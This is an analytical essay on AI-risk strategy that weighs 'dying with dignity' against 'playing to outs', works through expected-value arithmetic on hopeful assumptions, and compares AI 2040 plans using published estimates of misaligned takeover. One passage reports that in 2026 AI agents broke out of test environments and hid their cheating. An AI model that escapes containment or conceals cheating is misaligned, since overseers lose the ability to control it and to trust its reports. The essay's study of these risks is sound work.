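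A commenter on Ladish's post argued that in most games even the worst win is better than the best loss, so a player should take any out, whatever it sacrifices. Outside games, a drastic action that improves humanity's chances by 2% might be worth a lot of pain, but one that improves them by 0.02% might not be. Talking about outs can make people forget to check whether the improvement is large enough to justify the harm.

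Ladish says that looking for outs doesn't justify crazy or violent plans, most of which would fail anyway. Joe Collman, another commenter, answered that inventing a hugely damaging plan is much easier than inventing one that solves the problem, so a slogan can do harm even if it misleads very few people. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is not very reassuring, because the attack still killed more than a dozen people.

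### What keeps people working

Nobody has measured how either slogan affects people. The evidence consists of what readers said about themselves, which varied widely. One of the first people to reply to Yudkowsky's essay was furious and said that aiming to die with dignity amounted to giving up. They didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future. Another reader said they were going drinking. A third wrote that the essay had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, after they realised that they couldn't leave it to the experts. They set aside four days that month to start.

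Ladish had spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had become less motivated because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. Ladish thought the effect was real but didn't know how large it was. He was very confident that thinking about dignity was bad for him, and somewhat confident that his alternative, thinking about outs, helped people like him, but not very confident that it would suit people in general.

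Some readers preferred dignity because it is uncomfortable. One argued that if survival depends on using a lucky break at the last minute, the people involved should already have faced the possibility of death. On this view, anyone who finds the subject too depressing while the danger is still some way off may cope even worse when it arrives. Another reader had needed a period of mourning and acceptance, in 2017, but didn't want to work in that mood every day, and expected many people who had absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings to do better work by thinking about outs.

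Yudkowsky's MIRI colleague told people to try both attitudes and keep whichever worked, and that is probably the sensible conclusion. People may lose the will to work if they focus on dignity, or underestimate how bad things are if they focus on outs.

Neither attitude helps if the forecast behind it is wrong. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* calls the view that everyone will almost certainly die soon mistaken, and very damaging if the community widely adopts it. It also disputes that Yudkowsky has an exceptionally good record of predictions. Someone who expects a 40% chance of survival doesn't need techniques for working without hope, and adopting them could make their work worse.

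For those who did accept the forecast, the distress could last for years. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* recalls that several events in April 2022 made many people much more pessimistic. Its author responded at the time with a short guide that told readers to be gentle with themselves and not to act rashly or unilaterally. The author still stands by that advice, but no longer thinks it is a full answer for someone who expects to lose everyone they value within a decade or two.

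### Outs that nobody has noticed

Collman's main objection to playing to one's outs is that people don't know all their outs. An apparent out may not be real, and the ones a person can name may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who sacrifices everything for a known out may ruin several others without noticing. A person can make this mistake just by forgetting to ask whether any other hope exists, without consciously deciding that none does.

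Another commenter, who seemed to know the card games well, said that a player's best out is sometimes that the next few turns will be less devastating than they look. A player who overlooks this will make a desperate move when an ordinary good one would have been better.

The earlier card game, in which the player can attack or heal, shows how much this matters. If the position is as bad as it looks, attacking wins one time in thirty and healing only delays defeat. But if the opponent has a weak hand, the game will go on for many more turns, and a player who healed will win half the time, compared with only 20% for one who used up the card on an early attack.

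| Chance that the opponent's hand is weak | Chance of winning after attacking | Chance of winning after healing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 15% |

Attacking is right only if the player is more than 90% sure that the game is nearly lost. If there is a 30% chance that the player is wrong about this, attacking throws away almost half of the player's chances. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but some threshold exists whenever the ordinary move is much better in a position that is still open.

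Ordinary moves in AI safety include training researchers, keeping the trust of officials, and staying on speaking terms with people at the leading companies. These are useful in many futures, including some that nobody has thought of. One commenter advised people not to get too clever, and to promote alignment research and persuade friends rather than, say, plan psychological warfare against OpenAI. Aiming for dignity has an advantage here because it leads people to do careful work that stays useful even if their assumptions are wrong.

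The danger grows when many people choose their own outs. Another commenter expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would work at cross-purposes. If one person tries to keep a careful company in the lead while another tries to shut it down, each may destroy the other's out.

Ladish replied that finding outs is no harder than finding ways to increase dignity, and that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people will have worked out a path and followed it. He thought having too few people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than having people make dangerous ones. The commenter who had written about card play thought that if the advice amounts to learning more about the state of the game, people should say that and drop the talk of outs.

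MIRI's change of strategy supports the warning about unknown outs, because a list of outs based on Yudkowsky's 2022 essay would have omitted the government-agreed halt that MIRI chose to pursue two years later. Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that the problem wasn't mainly social or political. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, he expected Facebook's researchers to destroy the world perhaps a year later. But MIRI (2024) reported in its April newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. MIRI also said in its strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

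## The case against planning around a hopeful assumption

Staying ready for an out that nobody has noticed takes patience. People who accept a forecast as bleak as Yudkowsky's are often tempted instead to pick a definite assumption that would make survival possible and plan as if it were true. For example, a researcher might think humanity is doomed, whatever anyone does, unless AI systems keep the goals they learned in training as they become more capable. The researcher then works only on plans that depend on AI systems keeping those goals, however unlikely that is.

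This expected-value argument is stronger than it sounds, because it can work even for someone who thinks the hopeful assumption is probably false. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to a bleak case where survival has a 0.1% chance, and 10% to a hopeful case where it has a 50% chance. By the p(1 − p) rule, a small push in log odds is worth 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.0009, in the bleak case and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025, in the hopeful one. So about 97% of the value comes from the hopeful case.

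That conclusion would hold even if the 10% were much too high. If the hopeful case had only a 1% chance, it would still supply about 72% of the value, and its chance would have to fall to 0.4% before the two cases contributed equally. Yudkowsky raised the argument in his 2022 essay and gave several reasons for rejecting it.

### Betting on a particular miracle

His most basic reply is that if a helpful surprise saves humanity, it is much more likely to be one that nobody chose in advance than the particular one somebody bet on.

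Suppose the 10% hopeful case is ten separate possibilities with a 1% chance each. A plan built around one of them might raise survival there by 2.5 percentage points, which adds 0.025 points overall. General preparation that helps a fifth as much in each of the ten adds 0.05 points. The specialised plan would also do more harm than good if it lowered survival by just 0.3 points in each of the other nine.

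This reply refutes the argument in principle whenever the argument relies on a single named assumption, because it shows that humanity isn't doomed if that assumption is false. But it doesn't refute the broader idea that a pessimist's work matters most in futures where the pessimist is wrong. Yudkowsky's own advice in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, to prepare for an unknown miracle, depends on that idea, since most of the preparation is useful only if a miracle comes.

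In another of MIRI's published conversations, Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether the chance of being saved by a miracle was more or less than 10%. Yudkowsky said less, largely because people seemed so unprepared to use one. If a helpful surprise had a 30% chance of happening and people were ready to use one in ten of them, the chance of survival would be 3%. Doubling that readiness would raise it to 6%, without anyone having to guess what the surprise would be.

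### Assumptions that pile up

People also rarely stop at one hopeful assumption. Yudkowsky describes people who keep meeting unpleasant facts and decide each time that they may as well assume the fact is false, because they are doomed if it is true.

Suppose a plan works only if the leading company has a year's lead, its models are honest enough to help with alignment research, nobody steals them, and the government doesn't interfere. If these conditions are independent and each has a 20% chance, the chance that all four hold is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The table shows how the value of a small push changes as assumptions are added, given a 50% chance of survival when all of them hold and a 0.1% chance otherwise.

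| Assumptions needed | Chance that all hold | Share of the value that lies where they hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 98% |
| 2 | 4% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 7% |

By the fourth assumption, most of the value is again in the bleak case the planner had decided to ignore. Each step looked reasonable because the planner compared a 20% chance with almost certain death and forgot how unlikely the earlier assumptions had already made the scenario.

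Yudkowsky says that if expected utility ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it exactly once. That is a good rule of thumb, but by the arithmetic here, a person could make two or three such assumptions. The assumptions might also be connected. If slower AI progress than expected would make all four true, the chance that they all hold could be close to 20%.

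So this reply is a warning against misuse. Someone who writes down every assumption and multiplies the probabilities has already addressed it. Yudkowsky complains that people who plan around hopeful assumptions usually don't notice when they are making one, let alone keep count.

### How an assumption becomes 70% likely

Yudkowsky also thinks people badly overestimate their schemes' chances of working. In a field as new and unforgiving as alignment, he says, a scheme that seems 40% likely to work has no chance, and even one that looked certain to him might have a 50% chance. Those figures are his impressions, but a small experiment shows how such overestimates can happen.

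*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* describes a workshop exercise that uses the puzzle game Baba Is You. Players normally learn the rules of a level by moving things around. In the exercise, they had to write out a complete solution before making a move, and give a probability for each step.

Three fairly young alignment researchers tried it, each alone with the organiser. Each studied the level, said it looked basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. When the plan failed, they found another assumption they wouldn't otherwise have believed and gave that about 70% too. All nine of their predictions were wrong. If their estimates had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of that would have been less than one in 20,000.

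A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of their chances. A third estimated about even odds of success on each of three attempts, failed every time, and came away doubting whether long-term planning was possible.

This evidence comes from very few people, and puzzle designers try to mislead players in a way that nature doesn't. But every level has a solution, which nobody can promise for alignment, so if a level could be solved only under some assumption, that assumption had to be true. The researchers therefore misjudged more than how likely their assumptions were, because they also wrongly believed that nothing else could work. Someone who says that humanity is doomed unless X is true can make the same mistake.

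Overconfidence changes the numbers in the argument but doesn't refute it. A planner who lowers the probability of an assumption from 70% to 1% will still find most of the value in the hopeful case. Yudkowsky's figure of 0% would refute the argument, but nobody can show from failed puzzles that an assumption about AI has less than a one in 250 chance of being true.

### Schemes with nothing to lose

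Yudkowsky expects most desperate schemes to do harm, partly because the people who invent them answer every objection by saying that everyone is doomed anyway, and have stopped looking for side effects. Such schemes also take money and people away from work that plans for the expected course of events, which is the work that would prepare humanity to use a lucky break.

If the two cases in the opening example were the only ones, harm in the bleak case couldn't overturn the argument. Raising the log odds of survival by 0.1 in the hopeful case adds 2.5 points to survival there, or 0.25 points overall. A scheme that did this but removed every chance of survival in the bleak case would lose only 0.09 points overall (0.9 × 0.1). But if the chance of survival in the bleak case were 3%, the same scheme would lose 2.7 points to gain 0.25.

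A commenter on Ladish's post pointed out that a plan built on an assumption is likely to do harm in worlds where the assumption is false, and that this is especially bad if several groups commit to different plans. Suppose ten groups each bet on a different assumption, exactly one of which is true. Each plan raises the chance of survival by five percentage points if its own assumption is true and lowers it by one point if not. Whichever assumption is true, one plan adds five points and the other nine subtract nine in total. The chance of survival therefore falls by four points, even though each group can correctly say that its plan helps in the world it is planning for.

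Expected-value reasoning can account for all this if people count the harm as well as the benefit. The reply therefore refutes the common shortcut of assuming that a doomed world has nothing left to lose, but not expected-value reasoning itself.

### Planning for a case without believing it

Yudkowsky's objection is as much about belief as about strategy. He says people who condition their picture of the world on something false have "mentally stepped out of reality". But a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and a researcher can choose a project because it would help if an assumption were true, while giving that assumption only a 10% chance.

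Suppose the project would take three years, and a three-month test could show whether X is true. A researcher who still gives X a 10% chance will run the test first, because nine times out of ten it frees almost three years for something else, while one who has come to believe X will see no reason to. The first researcher will also tell funders about the 10% estimate and ask what the project would achieve if X were false.

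People can catch themselves drifting into belief in X by imagining that the alternative were less frightening. Whether X is true has nothing to do with how bad things would be without it. If someone thinks X is 70% likely when the chance of survival without it is 0.1%, but would call it 20% likely if that chance were 40%, their higher estimate is probably due partly to fear. The organiser of the puzzle exercise is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions and think through what they would do if those were wrong.

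A recent case for slow research separates the two things fairly well. *FAQ*, a 2026 post on whether advanced AI will come too soon for reprogenetics to help, defends work on the genetic engineering of human embryos. The hope is that more intelligent people could eventually solve alignment or find another way to avoid catastrophe, but the children would need at least 15 to 20 years to grow up. *FAQ* expresses doubt that AI will come that soon, then calculates what the work would be worth assuming that it probably will.

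Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds an AI capable of taking over. The chance that nobody has done so after 40 years is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, and after 50 years it is about 0.5%, so making the world safe by year 40 instead of year 50 would prevent catastrophe in about 1% of cases. With a yearly chance of 5%, the benefit would be about five percentage points. These numbers don't depend on assuming that AI is far away, but they do depend on the large assumption that the research would make the world safe once it succeeded.

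Allowing for an error anywhere in a model is also different from betting on a particular one. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the commentator Richard Hanania imagines ten arguments against the view that AI will destroy humanity, each with a 20% chance of being right. If any one of them would be enough, the chance that the pessimists are wrong is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. That would be a good reason to doubt the forecast, but a plan built around one of the arguments would still have only a 20% chance of resting on a correct one.

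The 89% figure also depends on the ten arguments being independent and each being enough to prevent disaster by itself. If all ten rest on the same idea, they are right or wrong together and the figure is 20%. Optimists who list objections and planners who pile up assumptions can both make the mistake of multiplying probabilities without checking how they are connected.

### Hard and easy alignment

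People most often choose to assume that alignment is easy. About a year after Ladish's post, Tamsin Leake, who was working on a plan for the hard version of the problem, urged others to keep working on it too. In the hard case, powerful AI systems by default pursue things people don't care about and destroy everything of value along the way. The easy case covers every view that some of this is wrong and survival is more likely.

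Leake compared the case where alignment is easy with the case where it is hard by multiplying the probability of each by how much good someone could do in it. Leake thought it wasn't unreasonable for people to act as if alignment were easy because they would be doomed if it were hard, but still considered this a mistake. Leake judged that the hard case was likely enough, and that Leake's own plan for it seemed workable enough, for the plan to be worth continuing.

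So Leake accepts the arithmetic but disputes the numbers used in it. Suppose the hard case has a 70% chance and the easy case 30%. If a plan for the hard case would raise the chance of survival there by one percentage point, and work on the easy case would raise it there by two, the plan adds 0.7 points overall and the easy-case work adds 0.6. If the plan would add only a tenth of a point in the hard case, as someone with Yudkowsky's pessimism might say, it adds just 0.07 overall, and the easy-case work is better. Leake's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on having a plan that might work.

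The hopeful case can also be so easy that more safety effort adds little. If the chance of survival in the opening example's hopeful case were 97% instead of 50%, the same push would be worth only about a seventh as much overall. Someone who wants to assume a future where their work is useful needs one where alignment is hard enough to require help.

Leake's other reason is that people should cooperate with their counterfactual selves, meaning the people they would have been if the facts had been different. Before learning anything about alignment, people could agree that whoever turns out to face a hard problem will work on it. Anyone who then assumes the problem is easy breaks the agreement. If everyone does this, nobody will be working on the hard problem when alignment is in fact hard.

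Agreeing on a policy beforehand gives people a reason to resist a comforting assumption, but the agreement is only as good as the policy. If work on the hard problem were hopeless, people deciding beforehand would agree to work on the easy case instead. The appeal to a prior agreement therefore still depends on Leake's comparison of the two kinds of work.

In a follow-up comment, Leake added that whether alignment is hard is a logical fact, so like the truth of a theorem, it is the same in every timeline. People therefore can't treat the easy case as a set of other timelines that they might save. They can still give a probability to a theorem nobody has proved, so the comparison doesn't change. But a bet on easy alignment would succeed in every timeline or in none, which is a reason for a community to keep some people on each problem. The counterfactual selves also become harder to understand,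 because if alignment is hard, nobody could ever have faced an easy version.

Some readers thought Leake was worried about the wrong thing. One replied that this had nothing to do with playing to outs, because the evidence suggested that alignment isn't hard. That reader was impressed by a technique that trains a language model on human preferences from the start, instead of correcting it afterwards. Another reader also thought alignment was probably easy, but objected that nobody knew how well the technique would work once further training turned the model into an agent.

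Some people believe alignment is easy because of the evidence, largely evidence about how models behave. Yudkowsky's replies to the "doomed unless X" argument don't apply to them, because they aren't making that argument. According to *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, models haven't had thoughts of taking over so far, even though their training data includes stories about it, so there is little reason to expect them to start. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, for relying on parables and analogies instead of a testable theory.

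In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher considers most current language models pretty well aligned but expects alignment to become substantially harder. One reader replied that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge.

The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and hid their cheating, count against the most relaxed version of the easy-alignment case. They also fit the bridge comparison, since people survived them and have started to respond. But pessimists worry about a later failure that leaves nobody able to respond, and good behaviour from weaker systems can't rule that out. These considerations should affect how likely someone thinks easy alignment is, but the fact that hard alignment would be terrible should not.

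### Writing off a world too soon

A pessimist can make the opposite mistake and declare a world lost based on a shaky estimate. In the opening example, the hopeful case supplied 97% of the value because the chance of survival in the bleak case was only 0.1%. If that chance were 3%, the two cases would be worth about the same, and if it were 10%, the bleak case would be worth more than three times as much as the hopeful one.

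Errors in estimating the chance of survival matter far more at the ends of the logistic curve than in the middle. Someone who puts the chance at 60% when it is really 40% will still value a small push correctly, because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6, but someone who puts it at 0.1% when it is really 10% will undervalue the push by a factor of 90. Nobody has data that could distinguish 0.1% from 3% for a technology that doesn't exist yet, so the "doomed" half of the argument is at least as doubtful as the hopeful half.

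The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg wrote about extreme probabilities like this in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). When an expert calculates a probability, they point out, it is really the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. The full estimate also has to include the chance that the theory, the model or the calculation is wrong:

chance of survival = (chance the argument is sound × survival if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × survival if it is flawed)

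Their example was the safety of particle physics experiments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a speaker at an Oxford conference who talked of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It also cites research that found flawed statistical results in a tenth of articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. When errors are that common, a figure as small as 10⁻⁴⁰ is almost no guide to the real risk, which depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is wrong.

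The same reasoning applies to a tiny chance of survival. Suppose an argument implies a 0.1% chance of survival, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of survival is 40%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4.1%, which is about 41 times the original figure.

An estimate of 0.1% can barely fall but can rise a great deal, so allowing for errors should raise it even if, as Yudkowsky would answer, most errors make things worse. If nine out of ten errors meant certain doom and only the tenth led to a 40% chance of survival, the overall chance would be about 0.5%, five times the original figure. For the same reason, someone who claims a 99.9% chance that AI is safe has to lower that estimate.

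Disagreement among informed people is another reason for caution. Alexander's older post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed estimates of the chance of catastrophe from 2% to over 90%. People working on alignment averaged about 30%, and Alexander's own estimate was about a third. Someone who thought there was even a 5% chance that Alexander was right could not put the chance of survival much below 3%.

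Anyone forecasting doom also has to predict far ahead. Karnofsky argues in *Success without dignity* that once people have aligned AI of roughly human ability, the world will probably change so much that almost any outcome is possible. Yudkowsky says that Enrico Fermi, two years before he built the first nuclear reactor, thought chain reactions were 50 years away, if they were possible at all. Yudkowsky uses the story to show that AI could come sooner than experts think, but a reader of Leake's post applied it to alignment. The story shows that an expert can misjudge a hard problem, but people remember such stories because the pessimist was wrong, so it doesn't show that alignment will be solved.

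Safety work aimed at a bleak future may still not be worthwhile, since the chance of survival there could be both uncertain and low. But before abandoning that work, a community should find out whether its estimate comes from evidence or from a single argument that everyone has repeated. It can do so with little effort by keeping a few people at work on that future.

### Living only in the good futures

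Planning around hopeful futures can also wear a person down. A writer on LessWrong compared it to a dice game in which the player ignores every roll that would lose anyway. This is harmless in a game, because the player still has the rest of life to go back to. But someone who approaches their whole life this way has nothing outside it to go back to, and each loss of hope leaves them fewer futures they can bear to think about.

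The writer thinks this also interrupts grief, because if nothing in the losing futures matters, there seems to be no reason to come to terms with them. Some people respond by playing to their outs even harder, while others decide that alignment is easy after all, that advanced AI will never come, or that the subject isn't for them. The writer had tried, with little success, to see alignment as a heroic fight to save all value, and wanted instead to face the possibility of failure and ask what it would mean.

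A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described a similar trap. Someone decides early in life to build a time machine because the benefit would be immense. Their prospects get worse over the years, but the stakes still seem too high to give up, so every new plan has to assume that time travel is possible. They might invent a flying car if they could accept a smaller ambition.

Savable probability measures where people's work could change the result, not where their lives are worth living. Ten good years before a catastrophe are worth having even if no one could have prevented it. Someone who puts off friendships, children or rest until the danger has passed may lose those years even if the hopeful assumption turns out to be true.

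Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he copes with the end of the world. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he says he usually answers that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that it isn't about him. He doesn't think the answer will help anyone else.

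## What published estimates imply

Most of the calculations so far have used invented numbers. *Comparing Possible Plans*, Eli Lifland's supplement to *AI 2040*, gives real estimates for the lettered plans. These are detailed enough to compare the value of a researcher's work with that of a campaigner's, and Hamamoto lists them as they stood in early October 2026.

For each plan, Lifland assumed that the US starts attempting it in early 2029. After considering the ways it might go, he gave his median estimates of the chance that people avoid a misaligned takeover and the chance of a great future. Five of the six authors also estimated how likely each plan is to happen.

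| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage of China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: leader spends some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Lifland writes that he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The supplement describes all the figures as rough best guesses and says the recommendation of Plan A doesn't depend on the details.

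Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, points out in a post for the AI Futures Project that nobody has worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth as Plan A, which makes the rivals hard to judge. Working through a plan can reveal problems that don't show up in a sketch, but it can also make the plan feel more achievable to the people who did the work.

In what follows, "survival" means avoiding a misaligned takeover, as in the second column of estimates.

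### An equal push under every plan

If each plan's probability is the middle of its range, and some research adds 0.1 to the log odds of survival whichever plan happens, the overall probability of survival rises by about 1.9 percentage points under the p(1 − p) rule.

| Plan | Midpoint probability | p(1 − p) | Points added to overall survival | Share of savable probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
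| A | 9% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 9% |
| B | 11.5% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 15% |
| C+ | 16.5% | 0.25 | 0.41 | 21% |
| C | 15% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 19% |
| D | 37.5% | 0.19 | 0.70 | 36% |

Plan D has the largest share of the loss that safety effort could prevent, but C and C+ together have about 40%. Plan D's share of the total expected loss across the five plans is larger, at just over half.

The shares mostly follow the probabilities, because p(1 − p) hardly varies from plan to plan. Lifland estimates that success is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible in any of these worlds. By his figures, effort matters about as much in the likely worlds as in the unlikely ones, so a researcher who accepts them has little reason to look for an unlikely world where it matters more.

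The midpoints add up to 89.5%, which leaves about 10% for Plan S, the indefinite halt, and anything else. That remainder looks sensible partly by luck, since the bottom ends of the ranges add up to 54% and the top ends to 125%. The two ends of a range also come from different people, so the midpoints may not describe anybody's beliefs.

Larsen gives Plan D a 50% probability, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30%, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. These estimates average about 33%, well below the 37.5% midpoint of their range, because Larsen's figure is so much higher than the rest. Using the average instead of the midpoint lowers Plan D's share to 33% and raises the combined share of C and C+ to 42%. Plan D would need a probability of about 41% to overtake them, and only Larsen's estimate is that high.

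Plan A's share is less certain. Rodriguez and Cox give a 5% to 20% chance to Plan A or something like it, a broader category than Plan A alone. If the chance were 20% and the other midpoints stayed the same, Plan A's share would roughly double to 19%.

As in the three-world example, using one average for each plan makes effort look more valuable than it is. Lifland's 25% for Plan D covers both races where alignment is easy and races where it is hard. Suppose survival is 10% likely in three quarters of them and 70% likely in the rest. The average is still 25%, but the average slope is 0.12 instead of 0.19, so the same effort is worth about a third less. The other plans contain similar mixtures, so this reduces the value of research generally and may not change the shares much.

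### Moving a point from Plan D to Plan A

A campaigner who moves one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the overall chance of survival by 0.01 × (72 − 25), or 0.47 points. To match that within Plan D, researchers would have to raise the chance of survival there by about 1.25 points, from 25% to 26.25%, since 0.375 × 1.25 is also about 0.47. That would improve the odds of survival under Plan D by about 7%.

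The required rise is 1.9 points using Lifland's 25% probability for Plan D and 0.9 points using Larsen's 50%. It should therefore be easier to persuade people to work on surviving a race if they think one is very likely, even if they agree with Lifland about how dangerous it is.

One of the stronger objections to Plan A that Mowshowitz lists is that it turns too few losing worlds into winning ones. By Lifland's estimates, if the US attempted Plan A instead of Plan D in 100 possible worlds, about 47 more would avoid a takeover, and AI would still take over in about 28.

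Lifland's 72% is for a typical attempt at Plan A, though, and a campaign may not produce a typical one. A campaign makes the difference in worlds where a deal was already close, and a deal that barely gets through may have weak inspections or little public support. The races the campaign prevents may also be less reckless than most. If survival were 60% with such a deal and 30% without it, each percentage point added to the probability of a deal would raise the probability of survival by only 0.30 points.

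A campaign can help without reaching Plan A. Moving a point from Plan D to Plan C adds 0.15 points, moving it to C+ adds 0.20, and moving it to Plan B adds 0.25. Someone who could move two and a half points to C+ with the effort needed to move one to Plan A would do better to choose C+. That difference in effort is plausible, because C+ needs no agreement with China and most of the estimated range for C+ lies above the range for Plan A.

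The authors have begun to work on that shift. According to Hamamoto, they published tentative proposals for American regulation in August 2026. One would make companies devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety work that outsiders can inspect. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models of limited ability, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. In September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race significantly.

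Plan C may be harder to bring about than it looks, because the AI Futures Project doesn't expect the leading company to have much of a lead or to slow down unilaterally to reduce the danger.

Making Plan B more likely also carries a risk that the survival column doesn't include. The authors worry that politicians could easily turn the plan into sabotage without the slowdown. That would leave the world with the dangers of a race, more concentrated power and an earlier conflict with China.

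### The dispute over Plan D

Lifland's co-authors agree fairly closely about Plan A, with individual estimates of survival ranging from 70% to 81%. Their estimates for Plan D range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt). Both ranges rest on looser assumptions than Lifland's main estimates, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the 45-point gap for Plan D is much too large for that to explain.

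The next table shows what the gap means for a campaigner and a researcher. Each row uses its author's probability for Plan D, and all three rows use Lifland's 72% for survival under Plan A.

| Author | Chance of Plan D | Survival under D | Points gained by moving one point from D to A | Points gained by a 0.1 push in log odds within D | Rise in D's survival that would match the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
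| Kokotajlo | 30% | 10% | 0.62 | 0.28 | 2.1 points |
| Lifland | 25% | 25% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 1.9 points |
| Greenblatt | 28% | 55% | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.6 points |

The campaigner does more than twice as much good as the researcher on Kokotajlo's figures, but only a quarter as much on Greenblatt's. Both results come from the same formula, and the two forecasters hardly disagree about how likely a race is. Greenblatt is more optimistic about how a race would turn out, which leaves less to gain by avoiding one and puts races on a steeper part of the logistic curve.

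To match the campaigner, researchers would have to improve the odds of surviving a race by nearly a quarter on Kokotajlo's figures, but by only about 2.5% on Greenblatt's. The same research agenda could therefore look inadequate to Kokotajlo and well worth funding to Greenblatt, even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

Using 72% for everyone probably exaggerates the contrast slightly. If Greenblatt's estimate for Plan A is at the top of the authors' range, the campaigner's gain on his figures rises from 0.17 to 0.26 points. With the 7% takeover risk Greenblatt gave for the 2025 version, the gain would be 0.38 points, still well below Kokotajlo's 0.62 and below what the researcher adds.

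The two also disagree about Plan C, and that affects which campaign to run. In the scenario's discussion of that plan, Kokotajlo and Larsen put the risk of takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. A *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* sides with the pessimists and calls takeover arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. (Lifland's median in the supplement implies a 60% risk, ten points worse than the figure he gives here, so even one author's estimates can vary this much.)

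For Kokotajlo, moving a point from Plan D to Plan C adds 0.20 points, about a third of what moving it to Plan A would add. For Greenblatt, it adds 0.25 points, which is almost the whole benefit of Plan A if survival under Plan A is 81%, and about two thirds of the benefit with the 7% risk from 2025. Someone with Greenblatt's views can therefore reasonably concentrate on persuading a leading company to use its lead for safety, while someone with Kokotajlo's views will see that as a poor substitute for a treaty.

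If Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's estimates get equal weight, moving a point is worth about 0.40 points and the push within Plan D about 0.49, close to the figures from Lifland's own estimates. Knowing whether Kokotajlo or Greenblatt was right would increase the expected gain. Suppose a grant could pay for either the campaign or the research. A funder who had to choose now would pick the research and expect to gain about 0.49 points. A funder who could first find out who was right would pick the campaign if it was Kokotajlo and the research if it was Greenblatt, and would expect to gain about 0.65 points, a third more.

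### When a deal fails

A failed deal also does more harm under Greenblatt's estimates than under Kokotajlo's. The race would restart with all the computing power that countries had built up in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the project's own figures to estimate how fast that race would be. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as it would have been without a deal. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast.

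A takeoff that would have lasted a year would then take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. With Kokotajlo's guess of a tenfold speed-up, it would take about five weeks in 2033, which is still very little time to notice a problem and respond.

Forethought argues that this drawback is small only for people who are very pessimistic about what happens without a deal. Suppose, as a deliberately harsh example, that survival is 85% likely if the deal holds and that nobody survives if it collapses. Someone who expects a 10% chance of survival in a race should still prefer the deal unless its chance of collapse is above 88%. For someone who expects a 55% chance, that threshold falls to 35%.

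Lifland estimated a 35% to 40% chance that a deal would collapse or lose much of its force within five years. Not every such failure would be fatal, and some deals would only weaken, so the true threshold for an optimist is probably higher. But the example suggests that an optimist about races should care a great deal about Plan A's kill switches, while someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo could accept the plan without them, as he does.

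### Counting great futures instead of survival

Plan D is called "atrocious" for two reasons besides the risk of takeover. Even if a company aligns its AI, its chief executive or the president could use that AI to become a dictator, and other countries that see an American intelligence explosion coming may start a world war.

Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of a great future by 0.01 × (42 − 10), or 0.32 points. The same shift raises the chance of survival by 0.47 points, but the two gains can't be compared directly because a great future is rarer and better than merely avoiding takeover. Measuring by great futures instead of survival matters for its effect on the choice between campaigning and research.

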